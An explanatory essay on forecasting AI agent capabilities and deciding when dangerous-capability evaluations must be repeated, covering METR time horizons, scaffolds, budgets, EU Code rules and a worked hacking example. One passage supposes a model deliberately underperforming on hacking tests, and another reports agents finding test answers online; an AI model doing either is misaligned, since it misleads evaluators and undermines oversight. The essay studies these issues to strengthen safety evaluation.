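Each point on these charts is the score of an agent, and the agents differ in their scaffolds as well as their models. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by trying options on a small set of development tasks. When it moved to its January 2026 suite, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had horizons. Of the rest, some were no longer available, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 predate reliable tool calling, so they would have needed major changes to the scaffold that handles it. Nobody can therefore rerun the whole series under current conditions.

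We can write the observed horizon as *M* × *G*, where *M* is the horizon with a fixed scaffold, tools and budget, and *G* is the factor gained from improvements to those. If both grow exponentially, their growth rates add:

1/D = 1/Dₘ + 1/D_g

Suppose better scaffolds, better tools and larger budgets would together have raised horizons by 50% a year with no change in the models. *G* would then double every 20.5 months, and an observed doubling time of 3.6 months would imply 4.4 months for the models alone. If *G* stopped growing, the horizon a year from now would be about 270 hours, rather than the 400 hours in the simple projection.

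The 50% is invented, and the real figure could be quite different. The trend also gets steeper when all the models receive a larger budget, because newer models use it better, as AISI's results for cyber tasks showed. A forecaster should remove the growth in *G* when estimating how fast the models themselves are improving, but include it when predicting what users will achieve, provided there is reason to expect that growth to continue. The shrinking gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench suggests that at least one part of it won't.

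### Errors in the human times

Any mistakes in the human completion times also carry over into the time horizon, and for long tasks those times are often guesses. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. METR's method treats each human time as exact and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Those people would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the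 analysis.

The doubling time is so stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is too short by a factor of *k*, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and the ratio between any two models' horizons doesn't change. Fast growth also limits how much such an error can shift a predicted date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by 3.6 × log₂ 2.3, or a little over four months, compared with more than eight months if the doubling time were 7 months.

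An error in measured task length that changes with the length of the task doesn't cancel out of the growth rate. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler needs METR's data to test for this and has asked for it.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going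 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A stretch of fast growth could thus come from the choice of tasks as much as from the models. This can't explain the growth since o3, whose horizon of about an hour and a half was already beyond the flat region. There could be another flat or steep region among tasks of several weeks, and nobody will know until METR or someone else tests enough models on them.

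### What a trend cannot predict

Neither method has any input that describes tools. In the formula y = σ(ez + f), the effect of the scaffold is included in *e* and *f*, so a new tool can change those numbers even if the model stays the same. GPT-4.1's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 14.6% to 35.4% when researchers replaced its keyword search with a vector index, an increase that no forecast based on the model's release date or rating could have predicted.

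A forecaster can add a term *g* for a tool that already exists, so that y = σ(ez + f + g), and estimate *g* by running a current model with and without the tool. For GPT-4.1 and the vector index, *g* is about 1.16. GPT-5 scored 58.3% with the original keyword search, so the formula predicts about 82% with the index, but it scored 73.0%. The correction was in the right direction but too large, probably because the stronger model was already better at getting around a poor search engine. Forecasters can't estimate *g* this way for a tool that nobody has built, because there are no runs to compare.

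Past trends in agent scores include the effects of earlier inventions, such as reasoning models and tools for running code. Extending a trend therefore assumes that new inventions will keep arriving at about the same pace and with about the same effect. That may be reasonable for an average over several years, but the trend can't be used to predict when the next invention will arrive or which tasks it will affect. This limits its use for safety evaluators, who may care about a single dangerous task that goes from impossible to easy in a month.

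The trends also can't be used to predict which interface future agents will have, or how well they will work through one that wasn't tested. If a model had a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, most of which need only a shell, the company with the expenses portal still couldn't infer how well an agent limited to the screen would file its claims. To forecast that, the company would need scores from several generations of models using the same kind of screen, and it would have to assume that the next generation will have the same access.

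## Deciding whether an evaluation result still holds

Someone who relies on an old evaluation result can keep it, qualify it by narrowing the conclusion or adding an expiry date, or repeat the test. The choice depends on what has changed since the test and on how far the score was from the level that would require action. If that level is a time horizon of 40 hours, a model that scored 1 hour can improve a lot before reaching it, but a model that scored 30 hours may pass it with the next update.

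### When the tasks become too easy

A test stops measuring the best models once they solve nearly all of it. METR's older task suite reached that point in spring 2026. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, few of which were that long.

The notice didn't apply to older models with horizons of a few hours. The suite can still show that a model with a horizon above 16 hours can complete long tasks, but it can't show the limit of the model's ability, which is what safety evaluators most need to know.

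METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release and published a summary in June. The tests used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, a small set meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still failed at times, occasionally because it misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper bound. Clearer instructions might also have prevented some of the failures, so the failures would have been weak evidence for a bound.

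METR still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more information that supported the same conclusion. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. This is a good example of a qualified result because METR said what its tasks could not establish and named the evidence it used instead.

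Evaluators can usually tell in advance that a suite is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Scores on the hardest tasks approach 100%, the estimated horizon approaches the length of the longest task, or the top of the confidence interval is several times the estimate. Until they have harder tasks, they should report the result as "at least" a certain level.

### Changes to the interface, tools and budget

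A result can also stop holding because people no longer use the agent that was tested. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the tools, prompts and settings in the test with those in use now, if they were recorded.

OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other models caused unintended outcomes while operating a computer. To make the comparison fair, it ran them all in one generic scaffold, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally have. The results are useful for comparing the models, but measuring how often the products go wrong requires a test with those protections on. OpenAI reports that Astra did even better with the protections.

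A new interface can make accurate old scores useless for comparison. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's test of interactive reasoning with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. OpenAI's chart showed this score beside those of older models run under less favourable conditions. The gap therefore includes the adapter's effect, and the simplest remedy is to rerun one or two of the older models with the adapter.

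Web search causes a different problem, because an agent may find a test's answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, an August 2025 paper by researchers at Scale AI, reports that agents with a search tool did this on three question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, they found copies of the test and its answers on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which would have changed the overall score by half a point at most. A leak that small can still matter if the conclusion rests on one or two hard questions, and a newer agent may search more persistently.

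If a transcript shows the agent opening a page that contains the test, that is a sign of a leak. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for this kind of cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before it settles the scores. Looking things up is not always cheating, though. If the company with the obscure software library gives its agent web access, a higher score reflects a real ability when the agent finds the manual, but not when it finds the finished repairs on somebody's website.

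A newer model may also need more time or tokens than an evaluation allows. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens across the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost four times the median for competing models. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A limit of 30 minutes, or of twice the median number of tokens, might have been generous for most of those competitors but would have stopped Fable on many tasks. The token counts include only what the model wrote, so they can't be used directly to set an agent's token budget. The share of failed runs that hit a limit is a better guide. If it rises from one model to the next, scores at the old budget are becoming less informative.

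### When a high score stops predicting useful work

Epoch AI has tested whether high scores carry over to its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools much as employees do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, each meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria.

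Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped Epoch AI's capability index, fell short of the standard for employees in Hong's November round.

The index was still a fair guide to which models were best. The best models at Epoch AI's work, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were also among the highest rated in October, when Astra shared first place on the index and Fable was close behind. Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, their tasks tend to be easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and other employers would have different standards. Still, an evaluator who wants to claim that an agent can do a job should keep a few tasks from that job and have the people who normally accept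 the work judge the results.

Some results were never sound. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and found one sound and three flawed, but had too little information to judge the other four. If reviewers find a flaw in a benchmark, evaluators should recheck every conclusion that relied on it, however recent.

### What current rules require

Developers of the most advanced models now have written rules for some of these decisions. In the European Union, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the code offers a way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026.

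According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the model's expected use. Examples include adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and amount of compute, and fine-tuning the model.

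Developers must also apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The last requirement is good because it gives developers a reason to record their forecasts and check them. The Code gives no number or formula for the margin. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain why the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

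Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the companies' own policies. The table compares them with the Code.

| Document | Regular schedule | Events that call for a new assessment | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | A material change through further training, new tools or more compute, new uses, a serious incident, or evidence that the old tests were misleading | State of the art, matched to likely misuse and expected use |
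| Anthropic | A report on risks every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Reports must include capability evaluations, but the reporting rules set no standard for elicitation |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval in its risk process | A new version whose improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable | Scaffolds, compute and other additions suited to the systems people will probably build |

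OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices fit the EU Code and a California law. Its approach is still based on its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cheap evaluations that OpenAI can run often and rigorous "Deep Dives" that it runs less often. OpenAI also treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. If it applies that principle consistently, it can never conclude from a low score alone that a model is safe.

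Google DeepMind's policy uses forecasting most directly. The company sets "alert thresholds" far enough below each dangerous level of capability that a model should not reach that level between assessments without first triggering an alert. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the thresholds. However, its stated conditions for a new assessment concern new versions of a model. If an outsider builds a better scaffold for an existing version, the company would have to notice this through its monitoring after release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

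The policy makes an exception for AI research. Evaluators normally have to allow for outsiders who put more work into elicitation than they did. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI to speed up AI research, so it may also use its own experience as evidence. This is reasonable for a leading developer, but it wouldn't work for hacking or biological weapons, where the people who try hardest are outsiders.

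### Fixed dates and triggers

Repeating evaluations at a fixed interval catches gradual changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and outsiders can easily check whether a developer kept to the schedule. But the same interval can cover very different amounts of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. If that pace continues, six months will bring roughly as much progress as a year used to. The published report leaves out much of the supporting evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

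Evaluations can be run on schedule and still be poor tests. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of where it had fallen short of an earlier policy. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had ended. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer for scaling that the policy called for. The delay probably made no difference, but the other two shortfalls could have made a model look safer than it was.

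With triggers, a new assessment is required when a change makes the earlier result lapse. Under the EU Code, a developer that deliberately makes such a change to its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This would apply, for example, to adding web search to a product if doing so would materially change what the model can do.

The Code covers "material" changes but does not specify how much extra compute or which new tools would qualify. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked which improvements to a released model should lead to a new evaluation, and how anyone could reliably tell when they had happened. Those questions are still largely open.

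For compute, it makes more sense to set the retest threshold as a ratio than as a fixed number of tokens, because scores often rise by similar amounts each time the budget doubles. An evaluator might repeat the test once users can afford four times the tested budget, so falling prices can also trigger a retest. For tools, a new assessment makes sense when the agent gains a new ability, such as searching the web or running code on a remote server. Small updates to an existing tool need only a quick check on a few tasks. The Code allows such lighter tests at points the developer chooses in advance.

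Developers can see much of what happens through their own services, but they can't see what people do with a model whose weights are public. For such models, triggers for re-evaluation are less dependable, and scheduled re-evaluations matter more. In general, developers need both, so that a re-evaluation happens by a set date even if nothing triggers one.

### One decision from start to finish

In this invented case, a developer wants to know whether its model can break into company networks without human help. The developer will add expensive protections if the model's 50% time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. It plans to release several updates before it tests again in six months, so the result must also hold for those updates.

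The developer first tests the model in a ReAct scaffold with 10 million tokens per task. It then tests the model with the best scaffold it can find, with a larger token budget, and with both.

| Scaffold | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Best available | 10.4 hours | 13.6 hours |

The better scaffold alone multiplies the horizon by 1.3, and the larger budget alone multiplies it by 1.5. Together they multiply it by 1.7, less than 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95. One possible reason is that the better scaffold wastes fewer tokens, so fewer runs need the extra budget. (The overlap could also go the other way, if only the better scaffold could keep a very long run on track.)

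Next comes growth. With a factor *E* for better elicitation, the earlier formula for a horizon *H* that doubles every *D* months becomes, after *t* months,

H × E × 2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.63 in six months. Multiplying the separate allowances gives 8 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 2.63 ≈ 41 hours, just over the threshold. Replacing 1.3 × 1.5 with the measured factor of 1.7 gives 36 hours, which is under the threshold.

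The growth allowance may also overlap with the other two. Past trends include improvements in scaffolds and budgets, so part of the expected growth may come from evaluators adopting the same scaffold and budget that the developer has already allowed for. Suppose, as in the invented example in the last section, that better scaffolds, tools and budgets would raise horizons by 50% a year without any change in the models. The models' own doubling time would then be 5.4 months, and the projection would fall from 36 hours to 29. Some future scaffolds will differ from the one already allowed for, so the best estimate is between 29 and 36 hours. The developer uses 36 to be careful.

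All of these numbers are uncertain, so the next table gives a cautious value for each, with a 1 in 20 chance that the true value is higher. The cautious growth values assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Better scaffold and larger budget | × 1.7 | × 2.1 |
| Growth over six months | × 2.6 | × 3.2 |
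| Growth over three months | × 1.6 | × 1.8 |

Multiplying the cautious values gives about 80 hours after six months. But that assumes all three estimates are much too low at once. If their errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the developer can combine them as

ln F = √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²)

where each *r* is the natural logarithm of a cautious value divided by its best estimate, and *F* is the factor to apply to the overall projection. Here *F* is about 1.6. The cautious projection is then nearly 60 hours after six months, well above the threshold, and about 35 hours after three months, which is below it.

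The developer should therefore state that it can rely on the test for three months, including for updates it releases in that time, if attackers don't have the budget for much more than 50 million tokens per task, nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, and no important new tool or scaffold appears. The EU Code requires developers to list conditions like these before release.

Suppose a public scaffold with a new debugging tool appears in the second month. A quick trial on some of the long tasks suggests that the scaffold makes the horizon 1.5 times as long. The cautious three-month projection rises from 35 hours to about 53, so the developer should repeat the full test at once. The trial may be too small to measure the factor accurately, but the developer only needs it to decide whether to retest early.

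If the developer left the model unchanged, the same score would support a different decision, because growth would come only from better scaffolds, tools and budgets. With growth of 50% a year, the best estimate after six months would be 17 hours, and the cautious estimate would be under 30 hours. The developer could keep the result for the full six months, subject to the same conditions.

A less precise measurement could make the result unusable from the start. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. With an interval that wide, the model in this example could already have a horizon of 44 hours, before any allowance for elicitation or growth. Testing more often wouldn't help, so the developer would have to repeat the test with more long tasks.

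### Whether stacked margins make every result a failure

One objection to adding margins is that evaluators can always find another uncertainty to allow for. If they add a margin for each one, every capable model will fail, and developers will learn to ignore the result or shrink the margins until their model passes.

The objection is right about simple multiplication. Suppose three independent estimates are equally uncertain, and each margin has a 1 in 20 chance of being too small. If an evaluator multiplies the three margins, the chance that the total is too small is only about 1 in 450, which is far more cautious than required. In the invented case, the evaluator would get 45 hours after three months and reject a result that they would accept using the combined calculation's figure of 35.

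But combining the errors is justified only if they are independent. If the model deliberately did badly on the hacking tasks, the measured horizon would be too low, and the trials with a better scaffold might miss the ability as well. Both errors would then have the same cause, and multiplying the cautious values would be closer to correct. Evaluators should use the smaller combined margin only after looking for shared causes.

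A developer that discovers an overlap just after its model has failed may exaggerate it to excuse the failure. Developers should therefore decide how to combine the allowances before they see the score, and publish the projection with and without the correction for overlap.

A model can exceed a margin without having failed. Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment, and if it turns out to be far from the dangerous level, the company may move the threshold. This avoids treating every warning as an emergency, but it also lets the company move a threshold because it is inconvenient, so somebody outside the company should review the reasons for the change.

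Testing more often reduces the allowance for growth, but not the uncertainty about what the model can do today. In the invented case, the cautious estimate on the day of the test is already about 21 hours. If the threshold were 20 hours, no testing schedule would let the developer claim to have shown that the model was below it, though the result wouldn't show that the model was dangerous either. The developer could add the protections, improve the measurement, or look for other evidence, as METR did with Mythos 5.
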